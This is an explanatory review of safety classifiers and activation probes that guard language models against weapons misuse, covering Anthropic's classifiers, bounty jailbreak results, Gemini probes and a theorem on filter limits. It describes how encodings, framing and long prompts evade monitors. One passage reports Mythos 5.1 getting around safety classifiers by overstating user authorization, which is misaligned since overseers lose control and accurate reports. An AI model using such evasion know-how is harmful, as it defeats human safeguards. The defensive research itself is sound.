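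The large improvement from the detectors might mean that encoded prompts stood out as unusual, but irrelevant material could have the same effect, so this needs a separate test.

The guard also had an advantage over an input filter because it read the model's answer as well as the prompt. In one example from the appendix, the user writes a harmful request in a simple cipher and the model answers in plain English. A guard could flag this conversation from the answer alone, even if it couldn't decode the request.

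## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: reading an answer together with its question

The guard model in MOOD read each prompt together with the answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in January 2025, at first used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. In January 2026 Anthropic presented a single classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt. When paid attackers tested both designs, the new one failed about half as often per attempt. There were so few failures that chance could explain the difference, but there is a good theoretical reason to expect an improvement.

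The classifiers protect Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one kind of misuse, which is helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Training examples from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is forbidden and which is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) prints in full a constitution for chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring or producing restricted chemicals, and it allows high-school chemistry, cooking and the properties of household products. It even allows some harmful subjects, such as fake IDs, presumably so that the classifier learns to ignore everything except chemical weapons.

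A language model turns these rules into training data. It writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. A program then translates, paraphrases or otherwise rewrites the examples without changing their content. Each new version keeps the label of the original.

This variation addresses unfamiliar encodings directly by adding more forms to the training distribution. It is also quick, because a developer can create harmful examples in a new language as soon as someone notices a gap, whereas OpenAI had to search for them in real traffic. Even Anthropic's pool of harmless examples came from contractors rather than real traffic.

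Unlike DecipherGuard's training data, Anthropic's included harmless as well as harmful examples in the altered forms. Because both kinds appear in every form, a classifier has to use the content to tell them apart.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifiers became less robust without the list of allowed content. This is likely because classifiers without the list wrongly flag more harmless text, so the operator has to raise the threshold, which lowers recall.

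### Stopping an answer midway

The user sees Claude's answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to act before the answer is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. The answer stops as soon as that probability exceeds a threshold.

In training, the classifier gets the label of the complete answer at every token, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. The main part of the loss is

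−Σ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)],

where the sum runs over all positions t in the answer. As training proceeds, the researchers gradually replace pₜ with the highest probability so far. If the classifier's estimates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the loss then uses 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. This fits the way the classifier works in practice. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer would have stopped at the third token, so the lower estimate at the fourth would make no difference. Training can become unstable with the highest value alone, which is why the change is gradual.

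The researchers also checked whether the system stops answers early enough. It blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attempted attacks, but in 1.17% of the attempts, the answer already contained harmful information by the time it stopped.

### What the first attackers achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs, and offered up to $15,000 for a successful attack. About 183 actively took part. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. Anthropic gave them ten such questions.

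Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need help with most of them. They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a process has 50 steps, and a person with an unguarded model completes each one with a probability of 95%. Based on the most successful attacker's results, they assume that someone facing the classifiers would get a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time, and that a partial answer lowers the chance of completing a step to 50%. The average chance per step is then

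0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). But this calculation applies only if one mistake ends the attempt. The researchers acknowledge that people can recover from some mistakes by asking again, so the real benefit is probably much smaller.

The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level, and no report answered more than five at the full level of detail. Some of these answers also scored higher than their usefulness warranted, because the automatic grader did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions.

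A later summary, Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bounty program for the first-generation classifiers. This doesn't match the results in the 2025 paper, so it may refer to a later round of attacks.

The prototype was also far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller, less strict classifiers. One for the same weapons topics had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. Another, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It increased the computation needed for an answer by 23.7%.

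The paper's three best-known results therefore come from two different systems. The attackers spent thousands of hours on a prototype that was unusable as a product. The 0.38% and 23.7% figures come from a system with a narrower task, which those attackers never targeted.

Most of the extra computation came from reading prompts. In a sample of real traffic, the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so prompts made up 97% of the text the two classifiers processed.

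### Attacks in forms left out of training

To test the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues built attacks from known methods, ciphers, translations and rewordings, and set aside 5,681 attempts that used methods or forms missing from the training data. They also removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the test focused on the most dangerous gap, text that the model can interpret but the filter may not.

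The model blocked 95% of the held-out attempts with classifiers and 14% without them. No single form produced answers to all ten test questions.

In MOOD, the best recall on held-out jailbreaks was 70%, but that test differs too much from Anthropic's for a direct comparison. Anthropic's classifiers covered one narrow subject and were trained on many other ways of disguising it. Anthropic also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, Anthropic's result is slightly too favorable.

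Much of the protection probably came from reading the answers. The output classifiers did better on the held-out attempts than on familiar ones, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the answer to an unfamiliar prompt can still look quite ordinary. They also suggest that the held-out disguises tended to make the model's answers worse, and a strange answer may look more suspicious.

### Why an answer needs its question

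Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old design had weaknesses when harmful content was scattered through the prompt or when the answer made sense only if read with the prompt.

An output filter can lack the information it needs to judge an answer. Suppose a filter is meant to block dangerous kitchen advice, and the model answers "Yes, you can leave it out overnight". This is fine if the question was about bread but dangerous if it was about raw chicken. The filter receives the same text in both cases, so no matter how well it is designed or trained, it gives both the same score and has to block both or allow both.

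Adding an input filter doesn't help either, because both questions are harmless. People should be able to ask whether raw chicken keeps overnight. Only the combination of that question and that answer is dangerous.

The old system flags a prompt x with an answer y if

S₁(x) > t₁ or S₂(y) > t₂.

Neither score depends on both texts. The new system calculates a single score S(x, y), which can be high for the question about chicken followed by "yes" and low for the same question followed by "no". Such a classifier could ignore the prompt and behave like an output filter, so in principle it can do at least as well as one. In practice this depends on its training, because a long prompt contains a lot of irrelevant text.

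Anthropic calls this an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone and can block it immediately. While Claude is answering, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. It stores its calculations for the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every batch.

Cunningham and colleagues didn't need any special training for this. Their existing input classifier already worked well when they gave it the answers too.

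### Thirteen failures against two

Paid attackers tested both designs by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table also includes two later systems that combine an exchange classifier with a first check that uses less compute.

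| System | Model it guarded | Serious failures | Attackers' queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

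The old design had about 19 serious failures per million queries and the exchange classifier about 9. To see how much this could owe to chance, suppose the two designs were equally vulnerable. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so it should have had about 3.7 of the 15 failures. The probability of 2 or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 25%.

So a result like this would not be unusual even if the new design were no better. The evidence is stronger if the two later systems are included, since they also judge answers in context. Together, the three new systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If the design were no better, the probability of so few failures would be about 4.5%. This calculation treats failures as independent, but one skilled attacker may have found several. The later systems also used newer classifiers, which could account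 for some of the improvement.

Attackers also seemed to need more time to break the exchange classifier, though this evidence too comes from only a few cases. Four of the attacks on the old design got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

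The number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort, because one attacker may plan each query carefully and another may send thousands of small variations. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight questions. The first two changes should have made the attackers more successful, so they can't explain the lower failure rates. The new questions could have been easier or harder than the ones they replaced.

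The two designs also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. In the 2025 paper, safety training alone lowered the success rate on a sample of the attackers' prompts from about 16% to 14%, while the two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. But models also differ in how well they follow complicated instructions, which could help or hinder an attacker.

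Extra strictness doesn't seem to explain the result. Cunningham and colleagues set both designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, the exchange classifier refused about half as often as the old pair of classifiers.

The main disadvantage was that the system became about 50% more expensive, because the exchange classifier uses a larger model for both prompts and answers, whereas the old output classifier was a small model.

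### Checking most conversations cheaply

Few conversations have anything to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. A cascade runs a small classifier on every exchange and sends only those it flags to a large classifier. The small classifier can have a low threshold without annoying users because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and the small one passes on a share r of the traffic, the average cost is

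c₁ + r c₂.

In Anthropic's first cascade, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a large one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, so the cascade used about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute.

This system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier. The cascade accounted for only part of the saving. Even without a small classifier in front of it, the updated large classifier would have cost a third as much as the original, partly because of more efficient software.

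A cascade can miss attacks that the large classifier would have caught. If the small classifier flags 95% of attacks and the large one flags 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%. The small classifier may not pass on an attack written in a form that only the large one can read. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, but it may flag a smaller share of attacks in unfamiliar forms.

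In the bounty program, the cascade had almost the same rate of serious failures as the exchange classifier alone. No attack produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on all eight questions. But experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak in a bounty program therefore doesn't show that none exists, and the same caution applies to the final system.

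That system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activations and needs almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so the system uses, on average, roughly 5.5% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. This is about an eighth of the first cascade's 43%, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. According to Anthropic, it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

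The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a filter judges real traffic without acting on it. At that rate, an active filter would refuse about 500 of every million messages.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, which came from an earlier set of classifiers with a different constitution. Compared with Anthropic's more recent version of the old design, which refused 0.073%, the drop was about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier and the first cascade did.

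Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure. None found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. One failure is too few to estimate a reliable failure rate, but the system seems to need much less compute than before, without an obvious loss of protection.

### The cost of disguise

Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful to the attacker, because the model has to interpret the disguise as well as answer the question. Romanised Bangla similarly made Command A+ less helpful with harmful requests.

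Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of them correctly in plain language, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another.

The real loss is larger than these figures suggest, because each question has four options and a model that guesses would score 25%. Suppose the model can solve a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

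k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75.

By this estimate, the model could solve about 66% of the questions in plain language, 10% with the first disguise and 32% with the second. The first disguise reduced its ability by about 85% and the second by about half.

This makes the defender's task easier, because a filter only has to recognize the encodings that leave the model capable enough to be dangerous.

However, Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's ability even less, because the two tested differed so much in this respect. The test also left out disguises in which the answer makes sense only beside the prompt, which the exchange classifier was meant to address, so their effect on the model's ability is unknown. A more capable model could lose half its ability and still know enough to help an attacker.

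### Anthropic's classifiers in late 2026

Anthropic now offers its most capable model in two versions with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Mythos as the same model with more permissive safeguards.

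Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the classifiers for an earlier version as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful answer. This description fits both generations of Constitutional Classifiers, so it doesn't show which design Anthropic uses. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. This disrupts the user less than a refusal, which may explain why Anthropic was willing to accept many false positives when it released Fable 5.

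Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened the classifiers. In July 2026 it added a new classifier to Fable 5 after a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that Anthropic can fix a known weakness quickly, but it is little evidence that the classifier would block unfamiliar attacks.

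*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%. It still blocked work that could serve both research and weapons, such as some virology. The size of the cut suggests that the original classifiers had blocked a lot of ordinary biology. The 0.05% refusal rate from the January paper may therefore not hold for these newer safeguards, which cover much more than detailed help with weapons.

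Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a similar compromise in cybersecurity. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. The classifiers still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did when that model was released. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

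The same document reports a problem that the 2025 and 2026 bounty programs didn't cover. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1, the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks by itself, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

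## Classifiers that read the model's internal activations: Google's Gemini probes

The first check in Anthropic's final system is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google's own probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest design missed 99% of these requests in very long prompts. A better way of combining the scores of individual tokens cut this to 3%.

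### How a probe scores a text

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the tokens have the activation vectors x₁ to xₙ and the weights are w, the simplest probe averages the token scores and adds a constant b:

z = (w · x₁ + … + w · xₙ) / n + b.

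The probability of harm is then 1 / (1 + e^−z), as in logistic regression.

If each token has two activations and the weights are 2 and −1, a token with activations (3, 1) scores 5 and one with (0, 2) scores −2. The average score is 1.5, so if b is 0, the probability of harm is about 82%. To find good weights, developers run labeled prompts through the model and record the activations, without changing the model itself.

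A probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Reflex-Guard's vectors come from a separate embedding model, which may not capture everything in a text that the guarded model does. A probe uses the guarded model's own internal representation of the text.

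### Can a probe recognise encoded requests?

If a model has correctly interpreted an encoded request, its activations may represent the meaning even though the text looks like gibberish. This is a hypothesis for the Gemini probes, because Kramár and colleagues don't report separate results for encoded prompts. Two other studies tested the idea directly.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and then tested it on text in five encodings. The model couldn't read them, and the probe's AUC was about 60%, close to chance. The researchers then trained the model to read the encodings but left the probe as it was. The AUC rose to about 98.9%, compared with 99.9% on plain text. (The paper gives the figure of 98.85% as a minimum in one place and a maximum in another.)

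If the probe had simply flagged strange-looking text, teaching the model to read the encodings should have made little difference. The result therefore supports the hypothesis, at least for one fairly small, specially trained model. It also shows that a probe can recognise only what the model can read, although a model can hardly fulfil a request it can't read.

The other study, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues' *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), examined services that let customers train a model further, which a customer could use to teach the model a private encoding. Across seven encodings, a probe correctly identified between 96.8% and 100% of harmful prompts, although three of the encodings were missing from its training data. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks only the text, identified at most 0.2%. A separate language model instructed to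 reject encoded messages caught every prompt in five of the encodings but only 45.8% in the hardest one.

Youstra and colleagues found that training on plain text alone was not enough, and that accuracy rose sharply once the training data included one family of encodings. But all the encoded test prompts were harmful, as in the tests of Reflex-Guard and DecipherGuard, so the probe may have learned only to flag encoded text, whether or not it is harmful.

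Misspellings cause a smaller, more local problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo sharply changes the activations at the affected token, but the change fades within a few tokens. A probe that reads only one position can fail if it reads at the typo. Reading a few tokens later avoids this.

### What Google tested

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that read the activations of one layer, halfway through the model. Harmful requests about cyberattacks are difficult to filter because they resemble both defensive security work and ordinary programming. For example, someone who asks how a famous break-in worked may be a student.

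The training examples were mostly short prompts and included only 41 conversations in which an attack developed over several turns. The tests then changed the kind of input in several ways:

- Long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary code. Some contained a harmful request.
- Longer conversations began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns.
- Known jailbreaks altered the wording of harmful requests.
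- Rewritten attacks presented a harmful request as part of a story.

Training on long prompts could have addressed the first shift, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the software has to keep moving data in and out.

### Averages, maximums and long prompts

The simplest probe fails on long prompts because it averages the token scores. Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, the five tokens of a harmful request score 9 each, and the probe flags any text with a total score above 0. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is

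(5 × 9 − 15 × 1) / 20 = 1.5,

so the probe flags it. If the same five tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average is

(5 × 9 − 9,995 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.995,

and the prompt passes. The highest token score is 9 in both cases, so a probe that used the maximum would flag both prompts.

A more advanced design, the attention probe, learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it can have the same problem. If it gives an important token about 3,000 times the weight of any other, that token has 75% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in a text of 900,000, because the small weights of the other tokens add up.

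Google's alternative, MultiMax, works in three steps. A small neural network first turns each token's activations into a shorter vector y. Several scoring rules, called heads, then score every token, and each head keeps only its highest score. The probe adds up these maximums:

z = maxⱼ (v₁ · yⱼ) + maxⱼ (v₂ · yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ (v_H · yⱼ),

where each v is the set of weights for one head and j runs over all the tokens. Different heads can pick different tokens. Adding more ordinary text can't lower any of the maximums.

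Harmless text can raise a prompt's maximum token score. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a very high score by accident, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. A probe that relies on the maximum is therefore more likely to flag a harmless prompt the longer it is, as a word list is.

A compromise is to average token scores within short windows and take the highest average. Kramár and colleagues used windows of ten tokens. With simple averages, a window containing all five harmful tokens from the example scores 4, while a window with one accidental 9 among nine ordinary tokens scores 0. The actual probe weights the tokens within each window, as an attention probe does.

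### The error rates

The table compares some of Google's probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt. The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
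|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
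| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Averaging linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The averaging and attention probes missed most long attacks, while MultiMax missed almost none. But MultiMax flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with twice as many heads flagged 82%. The window probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised far fewer false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests.

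The window probe solved the problem of length, but it missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash in each case. Probes trained on short prompts can therefore handle long ones if they combine the scores well, but they still often miss attacks that use a new framing.

Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the window probe outperformed all the language models, but in their table its weighted error of 2.50% is lower only than Flash Lite's. The smaller differences are also uncertain because the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks, of which the window probe would have missed 7 and Flash 14.

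The ranking also depends on how much a missed attack counts. In an alternative analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of the original weight and chose new thresholds. The window probe then had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The plain attention probe tied with Pro on overall error, even though it missed 92% of long attacks.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) also found, in *Speculative Probing*, that averaging can hide a short passage. They inserted personal data into half of a set of documents, each up to 2,048 tokens long, and trained probes to detect it. A probe that averaged the activations was right 72% of the time, while a MultiMax probe was right on all 100 test documents. The two probes read different layers, so the way they combined tokens may not explain the whole gap.

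Google also used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to search for better probe designs. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and independently found MultiMax early on. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.53%. This probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search used errors on some long prompts as feedback, so long prompts partly shaped its design.

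### Asking a language model when the probe is unsure

The probe and the language model make different mistakes, so Google combined them in a cascade. The system passes prompts with very low probe scores and flags those with very high scores. It sends only the prompts in between to the language model.

According to Kramár and colleagues, this system missed fewer attacks than the language model alone while calling it less than 10% of the time. With Flash as the second check, it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The improvement in accuracy is plausible but much less certain than the cost saving. The chart they cite for fewer missed attacks plots the weighted error, which includes false alarms, and most of the error bars overlap.

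As in Anthropic's cascade, if the first check confidently scores an attack as harmless, the attack never reaches the second. Google's work nevertheless informed the probes it now uses in public versions of Gemini.

### Anthropic's probe

Anthropic's linear probe reads every layer of Claude rather than one. During training, it averages the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens, so one accidental high score can't make a whole conversation look harmful. In use, it keeps a running average instead, so it only has to store one number. Cunningham and colleagues found that more attacks got through when the averaging window was much shorter or longer, or when the probe read fewer layers.

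Like Anthropic's 2025 output classifier, the probe judges unfinished answers but learns from labels for whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning. To prevent this, Anthropic weights the training loss at each position t in proportion to

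e^(zₜ),

where zₜ is the smoothed score. A position with a score of −4 counts about 1,100 times less than one with a score of 3, so the probe can treat the beginning as harmless almost without penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same rule gives the most weight to whatever looks most harmful, which discourages false alarms.

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get help with weapons. The probe stopped almost as many attacks as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the raw scores of the probe and that classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. Anthropic chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

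Combining the probe with a classifier probably helps because they use different information. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. In MOOD, by contrast, five similar guards mostly missed the same conversations.

In the second check, Anthropic's final system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Raw scores of 3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier give 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.2, so a high probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score. The main drawback was that the probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

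He and colleagues tried to reduce such false alarms. Because a few technical terms could dominate a probe's score, they changed Anthropic's design to average the eight highest-scoring windows instead of concentrating on the highest one. They also penalized uneven scores in harmless training examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, these changes raised recall by 35.55% relative to earlier probes. A short harmful passage can still produce a high score, because eight overlapping windows of 16 tokens may cover only 23 tokens. But long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms.

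### What probes learn from their training data

A probe can read a lot of information from a model's activations, but its training determines which parts it uses. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

A probe may learn to recognise a dangerous topic instead of a harmful request. Schwarz (*The Entanglement Wall*, 2026) trained probes for five models on openly harmful requests and ordinary harmless instructions. The probes separated these two kinds of request almost perfectly. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request about the same topic. At thresholds chosen on the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

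Other ways of training the probes on the same data blocked fewer legitimate requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs for three of the models, they could distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the original training data did not require the probes to learn it. That data also had only 100 requests of each kind, so a production probe might do better.

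A small addition to the prompt can make the useful information in the activations easier to read. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed the user's message with an instruction to classify the request, read the activations there, and removed the instruction before the model answered. They tested probes on datasets the probes had not been trained on, as Fomin did in *When Benchmarks Lie*. The AUC of a probe that read one position rose by up to about 4 points on average across datasets. MultiMax's AUC rose by 4.5 points on Gemma, 2.0 on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen, averaged over several instructions.

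The instruction worked about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". Being asked to classify seems to make the model's activations more consistent across sources. However, naming the real categories helped when the false positive rate was held to 1%, which is closer to how an operator would use a probe.

### One probe for each model

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so an operator that switches models has to train and test a new probe, as with a classifier built on embeddings. Further training of the same model is less disruptive. The probe that He and colleagues trained on the original Llama still worked after they taught the model new encodings.

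Using a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an online service usually receives only the text of the answers, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or add a filter that reads text.

Running a probe on a busy service is also harder than testing one. As *Undercurrent* (2026) explains, the software processes tokens from many users' requests together, and the arrangement changes at every step. The system has to track which activations belong to which request, or a probe could stop the wrong person's answer. It also needs a rule for whether to continue or block an answer when the probe takes too long.

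## A mathematical limit on filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter that reads only text must work out the meaning itself, usually with far less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, if certain widely accepted assumptions in cryptography hold, there can be models that respond to harmful prompts even though no filter that runs much faster than the model, however well designed or trained, can tell those prompts from harmless ones.

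### What each party can compute

The theorem about input filters involves four parties:

- An innocent prompt generator stands for honest users. It produces many different prompts, all with harmless answers.
- An adversarial prompt generator turns a harmful request into a prompt that conceals it. This takes little computing power.
- The filter allows or blocks each prompt. Its developers can train it on real data and try out prompts on the model, but the filter can't see the model's internals.
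- The model can spend about t steps of computation on each token, far more than the filter can.

The filter also has to let most innocent prompts through. Otherwise it could simply block everything.

In a revised version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap in computing power between filter and model is realistic. Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, and a much bigger guard would add delay and cost. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, adds two other reasons. If an operator had a trustworthy filter as capable as the model, they could use the filter instead, and a filter that capable would need safeguards of its own.

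These two reasons are strongest when the operator distrusts the model itself. If the operator is mainly worried about malicious users, it could reasonably use a second copy of the model as the filter and accept the extra cost.

### The input-filter theorem

Take any ordinary model M and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. According to the theorem, there is a modified model M′ and an adversarial prompt generator with three properties:

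1. M′ answers a concealed request almost exactly as M would answer the same request in the open.
2. On innocent prompts, M′ almost always behaves just like M.
3. No filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can tell the concealed requests from innocent prompts with more than a tiny advantage. Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The advantage is the difference between the shares of concealed and innocent prompts that the filter flags. If it is at most δ, then

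recall on concealed requests ≤ false positive rate + δ.

For example, with a false positive rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1 percentage points, the filter catches at most 1.1% of the concealed requests, barely better than flagging 1% of prompts at random. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the catch rate and the false positive rate move together.

The theorem requires a large gap between the filter's computing power and the model's. Ball and colleagues don't give a value for ε, but suppose it is 1/2 and the model takes a trillion steps. The theorem then covers filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A filter with a hundredth of the model's computing power could take 10 billion steps, so the theorem as stated would not cover it. Stronger assumptions about the cryptography might cover smaller gaps.

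The theorem rules out filters that are much weaker than the model, but it doesn't show how much computing power a filter would need. It therefore doesn't establish Ball and colleagues' conclusion that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability.

### Why the filter can't tell the prompts apart

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to create and locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation.

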